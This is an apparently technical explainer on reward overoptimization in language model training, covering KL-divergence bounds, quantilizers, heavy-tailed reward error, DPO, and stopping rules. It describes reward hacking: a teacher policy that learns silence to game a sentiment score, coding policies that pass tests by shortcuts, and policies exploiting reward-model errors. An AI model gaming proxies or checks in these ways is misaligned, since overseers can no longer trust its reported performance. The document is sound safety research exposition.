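The catastrophe arguments concern extreme outcomes more than averages, and KL divergence also limits how likely those can become. Let p be the probability of some outcome under the reference policy and q its probability under a policy within K nats. Sort all responses into those that lead to the outcome and those that do not. Merging responses into groups can only lower the KL divergence, because it ignores differences within each group. So

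q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K

On the left side, q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is never less than −ln 2, and −(1 − q) ln(1 − p) is never negative. What remains is q ln(1/p) − ln 2 ≤ K, or

q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) proves a more general bound in the same two steps. For a policy within 10 nats of the reference, the limit is as follows.

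| Probability under the reference policy | Highest probability within 10 nats |
|---|---|
| 1 in 22,000 (e⁻¹⁰) | no limit |
| 1 in a million | 77% |
| 1 in a trillion | 39% |
| e⁻¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 10⁴³ | 11% |
| e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1% |

An outcome with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the reference policy would never appear in any practical amount of sampling, but a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference can produce it in about one response in ten. For example, a policy that produces the outcome 10.3% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference is about 10 nats away. KL divergence is an average over the new policy's responses, so a 100-nat change in 10% of responses adds about as much as a 10-nat change in all of them.

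Catastrophes matter even at probabilities far below 11%. A model that answers billions of prompts will produce a one-in-a-million outcome thousands of times, and raising the outcome's probability from e⁻¹⁰⁰ to one in a million requires a KL divergence of less than 0.0001 nats. No practical KL limit is small enough to exclude that. The railway junction has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because the KL divergence rises only from 1.1 to about 1.65 nats as the chance of a crash rises from 0.04% to 6%.

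Applying the limit also requires a value for p, and nobody can estimate a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ by sampling. Developers also can't assume that p is exactly zero, because language models ordinarily give every token a nonzero probability. The limit is useful mainly because it holds for any proxy and any training algorithm. It does not show whether training tends to favor the outcome.

### Nats per token and nats per response

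All these limits use the KL divergence of the whole response. Training logs often show the average per token instead, which looks much smaller. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of models trained with RLVR, states in a lemma that the expected per-token values add up exactly to the total. An average of 0.01 nats per token therefore comes to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens, a plausible length for a reasoning model's chain of thought.

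Best-of-n has the same KL divergence, 100 nats, when ln n − 1 = 100, so n is e¹⁰¹, or about 10⁴⁴. At 100 nats, the KL divergence also no longer limits how likely training can make an outcome that had probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the reference policy. But a model with this KL divergence need not produce responses like the best of 10⁴⁴ samples. Suppose that in many places the reference policy is equally likely to choose either of two synonyms, and training shifts the choice to 90% against 10%. Each shift adds 0.37 nats, so about 270 of them add up to 100 nats without changing what the response means. A single shift to an outcome that the reference policy would almost never produce can also add 100 nats.

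This does not justify falling back on the per-token average. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a model to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. An unmodified base model, Mixtral, wrote the student's replies, and another model scored how positive their sentiment was, which served as the reward. The teacher had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because silence led to empty replies from the student, which reliably scored in the middle of the range. With 10 nats, it did the same less successfully.

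Most of the KL divergence came at the start. Once the transcript contained a few empty turns, the base model gave more of them a high probability, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer but kept the limit on total KL divergence fixed, the average per token fell, yet the share of empty turns stayed about the same with a limit of 10 nats and rose with 20. They conclude that developers should think in terms of total KL divergence. They also doubt that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing in even one in 22,000 of the human conversations behind such data. If they are right, the policy was more than 10 nats from the people the base model imitates, even when it was within 10 nats of the base model.

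A per-token average also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of "2024", which can take one to four tokens. Some systems divide the KL divergence by response length, which gives the same value to a 100-token answer that moved by 1 nat and a 10,000-token answer that moved by 100 nats.

### Nats that do nothing for the reward

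The synonym example separates a change in wording from a change in substance, and the same rule that adds up tokens can make the separation exact. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) considers an agent whose text a program decodes into actions, where many different texts produce the same action. The total KL divergence is then

KL of the choice of action + average KL of the wording, given the action

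If the reward and everything that follows depend only on the action, the second term has no effect on the reward. An ideal optimizer under a KL penalty would then leave the wording unchanged and change only the choice of action. Real training can also change the wording, in which case the total KL overstates how strongly training selected for reward.

To calculate the split, someone has to decide which texts count as the same action. This is easy for moves in a game but hard for open-ended answers, such as advice to a user, because tone and word choice may themselves affect the reward.

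Training methods also differ in how many nats of KL divergence they need for the same result. In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more than best-of-n both to improve the true reward and to overoptimize. Best-of-n only picks from the reference policy's own responses, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the last step produced. Without a penalty, the KL divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods. They add that a small, well-aimed change could alter behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence. KL divergence alone is therefore not a reliable measure of how strong the optimization was or how large its effects were.

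### Which measure answers which question

Proxy reward gained is a better measure than KL divergence for comparing two methods that optimize against the same reward model. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, though not identical. Raw scores have no natural unit, but the gain can be divided by σ, the standard deviation of the reference policy's scores. The ceiling on the gain from a given KL divergence also sets a minimum KL divergence for a given gain. If the reference policy's scores follow a bell curve, a gain of g standard deviations needs at least g²/2 nats. A run that gained 3 standard deviations needed at least 4.5 nats, so if it moved 100 nats, most of that movement was unnecessary for the gain.

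This measure stops working once the reward reaches its maximum. Suppose a model passes a coding test half the time before RLVR and always passes afterward. That improvement needs only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Further training may still change how the model passes, perhaps toward a shortcut the test does not catch, but the reward cannot rise any further. Win rates have the same weakness. Beirami and colleagues show that a best-of-n response beats a fresh response from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 99.9% for n = 1,000.

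The number of training steps is useful for tracking a single run and deciding when to stop it. It is a poor measure for comparing runs, because the effect of a step depends on the learning rate, the number of responses per step and the model. For example, Gao and colleagues found that after the same number of steps, their 6-billion-parameter policy had moved less from its starting point than their 1.2-billion-parameter one.

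Compute shows how many resources developers used for optimization and how much more they could use. The same amount of compute can produce very different amounts of optimization pressure, depending on the method. Best-of-n uses compute in proportion to n, but its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. With reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization, OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would have needed around 60,000 samples per answer to reach the same divergence. Larger models and longer responses also use more compute without necessarily making selection stricter.

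Total KL divergence per response remains the right measure for judging what a policy could do, given what the reference policy does. It also shows roughly how far training is from the exact maximization that the catastrophe theorems assume. A policy that always gives the single highest-scoring response is ln(1/p) nats from the reference, where p is the reference policy's probability of giving that response. If each token of a typical 500-token response has a probability of about 1/e, the whole response has a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, and a policy that always gives it is about 500 nats from the reference. If the highest-scoring response is strange, as edge instantiation predicts, the distance is probably larger. A policy only 10 nats away therefore cannot be an exact maximizer over long responses like these, but it may still have found a simple pattern that exploits the proxy, as the silent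 teacher did.

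## How a KL penalty limits optimization, and when it fails

Under a KL penalty, the best policy gives up some proxy reward to stay closer to the reference policy. A short calculation gives the exact tradeoff, which depends on how likely the reference policy was to give each response and how large the errors in the proxy reward can get.

### The best policy under a penalty

For a single prompt, the penalized objective is the average of r(y) under the policy π, minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, work out which policy maximizes it, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of the proof. The first step is to write out the KL divergence and collect everything under one logarithm, which turns the objective into

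−β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / (π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)) )

The expression π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) is almost a policy, except that its values need not sum to 1. Let Z be their sum over all responses. Dividing by Z gives a proper policy:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is then β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Training cannot change Z, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best policy. This is the formula from Goldilocks' Law with λ = 1/β.

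If response A scores d points more than response B, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by e^(d/β). If the reference policy gives both the same probability and A leads by one point, the best policy produces A rather than B 73% of the time with β = 1, and 99.995% of the time with β = 0.1. A response with a reference probability of one in a million has to outscore all others by 13.8β to reach a probability of one half, because ln(1,000,000) is 13.8. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches always giving the highest-scoring response, and as β grows very large, it approaches the reference policy.

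In training code, the reward model's score usually comes at the end of the response, while the KL penalty applies to each token, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Without a penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and it happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The best policy under a KL penalty avoids this collapse because it keeps some of the reference policy's variety.

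They read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, which updates a starting belief, the prior, using evidence. The reference policy is the prior, and e^(r(y)/β) is the evidence from the reward. Suppose r is the log of the probability that a response is inoffensive. With β = 1, π* is the policy we would get by sampling from the reference policy and discarding each response with the probability that it is offensive. With β = 0.1, a response would have to pass ten such checks. A response with a 90% chance of being inoffensive passes all ten 35% of the time, and one with a 50% chance passes 0.1% of the time. Lowering β therefore has the same effect as adding evidence from the same source, and if that source is biased, the policy puts more probability on the responses it wrongly favors.

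On this reading, training can fail in two ways. The target π* may be bad because the reward is wrong, or training may not reach the target. The second failure is common because developers usually stop training early. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping at a chosen KL divergence.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing β. They also don't explain why reward in RLHF experiments rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Normally distributed rewards would produce this pattern, because π* then reaches the ceiling of σ√(2K) exactly.

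### What the reference policy rules out

If π₀ gives a response zero probability, so does π*, however high the reward. But language models rarely give any response zero probability, so in practice the penalty discourages unusual behavior without ruling it out.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a good imitator of people cannot rule out much in unfamiliar situations. They analyze an ideal Bayesian predictor that uses every computer program as a hypothesis about how people act and assigns shorter programs higher probability. One hypothesis is that people behave normally until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever maximizes the reward. This hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary one until the event occurs, so no amount of data from before the event can make it less likely relative to the ordinary one. It starts with a lower probability only because its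 program is longer.

If the extra length is 20 bits, the predictor gives the strange hypothesis at least a millionth of the total weight. A policy that follows this hypothesis stays within about 14 nats of the predictor, however long it keeps maximizing reward after the event. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

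A policy close to an imitator can also be far from the people the imitator copies, as the silent teacher probably was. If the imitator and the trained policy both take some action one time in a thousand, and those people never take it, the policy's KL divergence from the people is infinite.

Nobody can build the ideal predictor in this theorem, and it is unclear how closely neural networks resemble it. The silent teacher is suggestive evidence, but it involved only one simple behavior. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but they know of no practical way to build one.

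### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to limit optimization, called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as the things a person might do, weighted by how likely they are. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

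A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so expected harm is also at most 1/q times as high. If q is 1%, that limit is 100 times. The designer does not need to know which actions are harmful or why for this bound to hold. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee.

A KL limit protects against rare disasters much less than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of a trusted distribution has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from that distribution. It can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most one in 10,000, but another policy with the same KL divergence could raise it to 38%. This is because KL divergence averages the log of how much more likely each response became, while a quantilizer limits the largest proportional increase.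 Best-of-n similarly makes harm at most n times as likely, because it can return a harmful response only if at least one of its n samples is harmful.

Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, argues that quantilizing works best when actions may have large hidden costs but no large hidden benefits. If hidden costs are small, the designer might as well maximize. If hidden costs and benefits can both be enormous, only pure imitation is safe, because a quantilizer might leave out the rare actions whose benefits offset the harm. Carey considers this last case the realistic one for a fully general, autonomous task, and thinks it is unclear whether any important tasks suit a quantilizer.

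*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. It also warns that lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly, and that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that are also quantilizers. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The bound also weakens over a series of decisions, because the factors from each decision multiply. An agent that picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution.

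### Heavy-tailed error

A KL penalty can fail much more completely if the proxy reward contains rare but enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Bell curves are light-tailed, and power laws are heavy-tailed.

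Suppose the error exceeds a million points with probability 10⁻¹² under the reference policy. A new policy raises this probability to 10⁻³ and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy reward rises by at least about 10⁻³ × 10⁶, or 1,000 points. Its KL divergence is

0.001 × ln(10⁻³/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) = 0.0207 − 0.0010

or about 0.02 nats. With β = 0.1, the penalty for this change is 0.002 points. If the proxy reward had followed a bell curve, 0.02 nats could have raised its average by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

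Even larger errors can raise the average by the same amount with less KL divergence. If the probability of exceeding t is 1/t², which matches the numbers above, errors over a billion points have probability 10⁻¹⁸. Raising that probability to 10⁻⁶ adds another 1,000 points to the average and uses 0.00003 nats. In general, if a fraction q of responses overshoots by t points, the average rises by about q · t, and the KL divergence is at most q · ln(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the reference policy's probability of such errors. The KL divergence per point gained is therefore roughly ln(1/P(t))/t. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, this rises from about 5 nats at t = 10 to 500 at t = 1,000. For the 1/t² tail, it falls from 0.46 to 0.014 over the same range.

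Kwa and colleagues prove this for heavy tails in general. For any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within that limit of the reference. They show that this also applies to language models, which generate a response token by token and receive a reward for the finished text. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small change in policy cannot raise it noticeably. With heavy tails, the formula for π* also fails, because Z is infinite and no policy is best.

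The name "catastrophic Goodhart" overstates the theorem, which shows that a policy can earn a huge proxy reward and still be no better than the reference policy. In the example, 99.9% of responses still come from the reference policy's distribution. The rest could be gibberish or dangerous, depending on which responses the reward model overrates.

If the tails are light and the error is independent of the true reward, the policy gains as much true reward as if developers had trained it on the true reward directly. This is because the factor e^(r/β) splits into one part for true reward and one for error, and the error's part has no effect on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward also has no upper limit, its average under the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

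The same division between heavy-tailed and light-tailed error appears when a system simply keeps responses that score above a threshold. A response can pass a high threshold because its quality is high or because its score contains a large error. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, then as the threshold rises, almost every selected response has a huge error and average quality, so the true reward returns to its level before selection. The true reward keeps rising if the error is very light-tailed and independent of quality.

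### How likely the failure is

The theorem for heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, reward and KL divergence would probably both keep growing, which might allow the true reward to grow as well. They are more worried about methods that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once rare errors account for most of the proxy reward, making those errors larger raises it much more than improving ordinary responses does, so the policy may give up quality to fit larger errors within the KL target.

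Independence between error and quality also matters, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models lack it. In their example, error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but occurs only in responses within one standard deviation of average quality. Very good responses therefore get accurate scores, while mediocre ones sometimes get much higher scores by luck. As selection becomes stricter, nearly all the top scores go to mediocre responses, and the average quality of the selected responses cannot rise above that middle range. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence probably explains why true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, even though reward models seem to have light tails.

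To measure those tails, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's responses both looked roughly like bell curves. The shape of Starling's scores on random text was ambiguous.

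A sample of 16,000 responses would almost certainly miss errors as rare as the one-in-a-trillion errors in the worked example, so Kwa and colleagues also used an algorithm that changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored only about 2.6 points above Llama's average, and Llama's log-probability for it was about −1,340. A policy that gave this response 1% of the time would raise the average score by 0.026 points, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats. Under the formula for π*, the best policy would give this response with noticeable probability only if β were below about 0.002.

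This is good evidence that one reward model doesn't have enormous errors that are easy to find, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does, because the penalty gives no guarantee if errors are heavy-tailed or depend on quality.

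*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a penalty that handles rare errors better by replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order. At order 1, the two are equal. At higher orders, large increases in the probability of rare responses count for more, and at infinite order only the largest increase matters, as with a quantilizer. In the worked example, where the KL divergence was 0.02 nats, the Rényi divergence is 13.8 nats at order 2 and 20.7 at infinite order.

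Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for a family of heavy tails that excludes power laws like 1/t². In their experiments, higher-order penalties also kept proxy and gold rewards in closer agreement than a KL penalty did. They created the heavy tails artificially, for example by adding heavy-tailed noise to the rewards, so the experiments test the remedy but don't show how often it is needed with real reward models.

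### Rewards with a maximum

A reward with a maximum cannot have heavy tails. The usual pass-or-fail rewards in RLVR have a maximum, so an error can add at most one point. The best policy under a KL penalty then has a guarantee much like a quantilizer's. If a fraction s of the reference policy's responses pass, the best policy makes no response more than 1/s times as likely as it is under the reference policy. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the best policy becomes the reference policy restricted to passing responses.

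The best policy under a KL penalty can still cheat. Suppose the reference policy solves a coding task honestly 20% of the time and passes by using a shortcut 0.1% of the time. Both earn a reward of 1, so the KL penalty preserves the ratio between them, and the best policy uses the shortcut at most 0.5% of the time. Without a penalty, as in many RLVR recipes, every policy that always passes scores equally well, including one that always uses the shortcut. The training algorithm then determines which of these policies the model learns.

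Capping a reward can also make it less accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Because profits are heavy-tailed, a designer might limit the reward to a fixed range, but then the agent has no incentive to seek larger gains or avoid larger losses beyond that range.

### Penalizing the states an agent reaches

For agents that act over many steps, developers also have to choose what the penalty compares. In one of the simulated environments in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A trained policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but over time the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing changes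 in how often the policy reaches each state (here, the patient's condition) or each combination of state and action.

They also replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which is the average factor by which the policy raised the probability of what it does, minus 1. In the example with million-point errors, this comes to about a million. They assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation ρ under the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations under that policy. They then prove that

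true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) )

If ρ is 0.8 and the proxy gain and χ² are both 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 3 instead, the lower bound falls just below zero, so the policy might be worse than the base policy. The bound does not require the error to be independent of the true reward.

The table shows the true reward (higher is better) in four environments. Each figure is the median of five runs using the penalty strength that worked best for that method.

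| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot with RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Each of these penalties prevented most of the damage from unrestricted optimization. In the pandemic and glucose environments, though, the policy trained with a KL penalty on actions performed little better than the base policy. For the chatbot, penalizing actions and penalizing states are equivalent, because each response is a single action. The small difference in that row comes only from using χ² instead of KL.

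Penalizing actions is a problem partly because Laidlaw and colleagues' version takes a weighted average over steps, so many small changes can add up to a large change in the patient's condition while the penalty stays small. Limiting the total KL divergence over the sequence would also limit how far the distribution of states could move, but it would penalize harmless changes along the way. Penalizing states avoids this, but the divergence is harder to calculate, and Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network to estimate it. They expect the choice between penalizing actions and penalizing states to matter more as developers train language models on multi-turn conversations and tool use.

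## What happens to true reward as optimization increases

Goodhart's law suggests that optimizing a flawed proxy raises the true reward up to a point and then lowers it, but the law can't be used to calculate where that point is. Researchers look for it in experiments where they can measure the true reward, usually by using a larger reward model or a stronger AI judge in place of human judges.

### A large reward model in place of people

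The standard design comes from the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their gold model and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

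One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 samples, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado. Its proxy score was much higher than the sponge's (0.90 against 0.23), but its gold score was −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the top answer was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts. The gold scores are also questionable here, since the pothole definition scored higher than the correct answer.

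### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the gain in gold score. Then

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · ln d)

The coefficient α describes the initial improvement and β the damage from overoptimization. Both depend on the proxy and the method. True reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. It returns to its starting value when d is twice its value at the peak for best-of-n, and e times that value for reinforcement learning. Since the KL divergence is d², this happens at 4 times and about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, respectively, whatever the coefficients. If the formulas hold that far out, a run can go well past the peak before the policy is worse than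 it was at the start.

With made-up coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain in true reward from best-of-n would peak at 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and return to zero at 25 nats. Reaching 25 nats would take about 200 billion samples per answer, too many to reach by accident. Reinforcement learning has no similar limit, because its KL divergence keeps growing as training continues.

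The formulas are empirical, and no one has yet derived them from theory. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then found that it still fitted new data up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula probably fails for very small d, because its slope goes to infinity as d approaches zero.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models did better, and their coefficients changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy, so almost all the benefit of a larger one came from a smaller β, which made true reward peak later and higher. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons instead of one made no difference, while a single pass over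 8,000 helped substantially.

The size of the policy made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked and the gap between proxy and gold scores were almost the same for both. The catastrophe arguments assume that a more capable agent exploits a flawed objective more thoroughly, and this experiment shows no sign of that. But it compared only two policy sizes, both tiny by current standards.

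Gao and colleagues also added a KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, penalized runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalized ones but no higher gold scores. The penalty made training settle at a point that an unpenalized run would have passed through, so it affected the gold score as stopping early would. In an online discussion, Gao and colleagues said they trusted this result less than their others because it was sensitive to training settings.

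### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. The best-known way to do this is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + a constant for each prompt

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the constant, because the formula depends only on differences between scores. Developers can minimize the resulting loss directly on pairs of responses. Doing so makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and β (here again the penalty strength) controls how far the policy moves.

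Overoptimization also occurs in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. They approximated true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak constraint usually reached their highest win rate after training on only the first quarter of the data.

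Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula. So the evidence for a hump is much stronger than the evidence for any particular equation.

Model size did matter here. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This may be consistent with the earlier result on policy size, because in DPO the policy is also the reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models reduce overoptimization.

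Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline partly to how little the preference data constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the new policy also gives them equal probability. The new policy can do this whether it answers C almost always or almost never, because the data don't compare C with anything. Real preference data also lack comparisons for nearly all possible responses. A KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples would penalize a shift toward C, but DPO's loss is computed only on the responses in its dataset.

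### How much optimization the data can support

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with larger models to learn how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their theory, in which K nats of optimization and M comparisons each cap the gain in true reward, implies that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, arranged them in pairs, and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. To test the proxies, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with increasing n, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

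For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, and a curve in log M explained 99.0%. A curve in √M explained 80% and a straight line in M 57%, so the returns to data clearly diminish very quickly. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better than √(log M), but √(log M) had a small, statistically significant advantage for the two larger proxies with exact labels. Each fit uses only ten proxies, so I would not put much weight on the exact form.

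The law implies that developers should increase the KL budget with the logarithm of the data. For 300,000 comparisons, the upper bound is 13.3 nats, and Aouad and colleagues construct a case in which gains continue up to about 6.7 nats. Ten times as much data would add between 1.2 and 2.3 nats. These budgets assume efficient optimization. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, without training a policy, and reinforcement learning uses many more nats for the same gain. The largest n corresponds to only about 8 nats, so the experiments test how the peak grows with data but don't test the 13.3-nat upper bound.

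In this theory, true reward levels off instead of falling. The proxy is the expected true reward of each response given the comparisons, so a response that nobody compared gets the average score. A policy's expected true reward therefore equals its expected proxy reward, however hard it optimizes the proxy. Real reward models extrapolate to responses unlike any in their data and can be confidently wrong about them, which can make true reward fall.

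### Why true reward sometimes falls

Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't have to make true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks responses perfectly, so optimizing it does no harm. With other errors, true reward can fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

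In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often optimizing a proxy first raises and then lowers true reward in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a corner. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, blended them to make proxies at varying distances from the true reward, and increased the optimization pressure step by step. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on how they generated the worlds and rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often the same pattern would occur in language model training.

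Their explanation is geometric. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies fill a region with flat walls. The proxy and the true reward each have a direction in which they rise fastest. If the angle between these directions is less than 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises true reward. But the optimizer eventually hits a wall and has to move along it, and the direction along the wall that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

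### A stopping rule with a guarantee

This picture leads to a rule for stopping in time. Suppose the optimizer is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, so that the proxy rises at cos φ times its fastest possible rate. If the true reward's direction lies within an angle θ of the proxy's, it is at most φ + θ away from the direction of movement. True reward is then sure to rise as long as φ + θ is below 90 degrees, which is the same as

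cos φ > sin θ

The rule is to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its fastest rate, where the angle θ is a limit on how wrong the proxy can be. For θ = 30 degrees, the threshold is half the fastest rate. The developer only needs to know θ and doesn't have to measure true reward during the run.

In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every decline. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops optimization as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ might fall, even if the actual true reward would have kept rising. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer sets θ too low. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from a costly but trustworthy source, such as expert judgment. Applying the rule to a language model would also require estimating how often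 the policy visits each of a huge number of states, which they expect to be resource-intensive and noisy.

### Who notices the peak in a real run

Developers of language models stop early in a less formal way. They save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, evaluate them, and keep the best one. They can recognize a peak only after evaluation scores have started to fall, so they have to train past it and then go back to an earlier checkpoint. The training reward doesn't show where the peak is, because it keeps rising. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found almost no relationship between the DPO loss and the win rate. Developers therefore need a measure other than the training objective to choose a checkpoint.

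One way to estimate true reward is to use a second reward model. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, and optimized the policy against only one of them. When the two models' scores diverge, the policy is exploiting quirks of the model it was optimized against. This method misses any error that both models share, such as a preference for flattery learned from the raters behind both halves.

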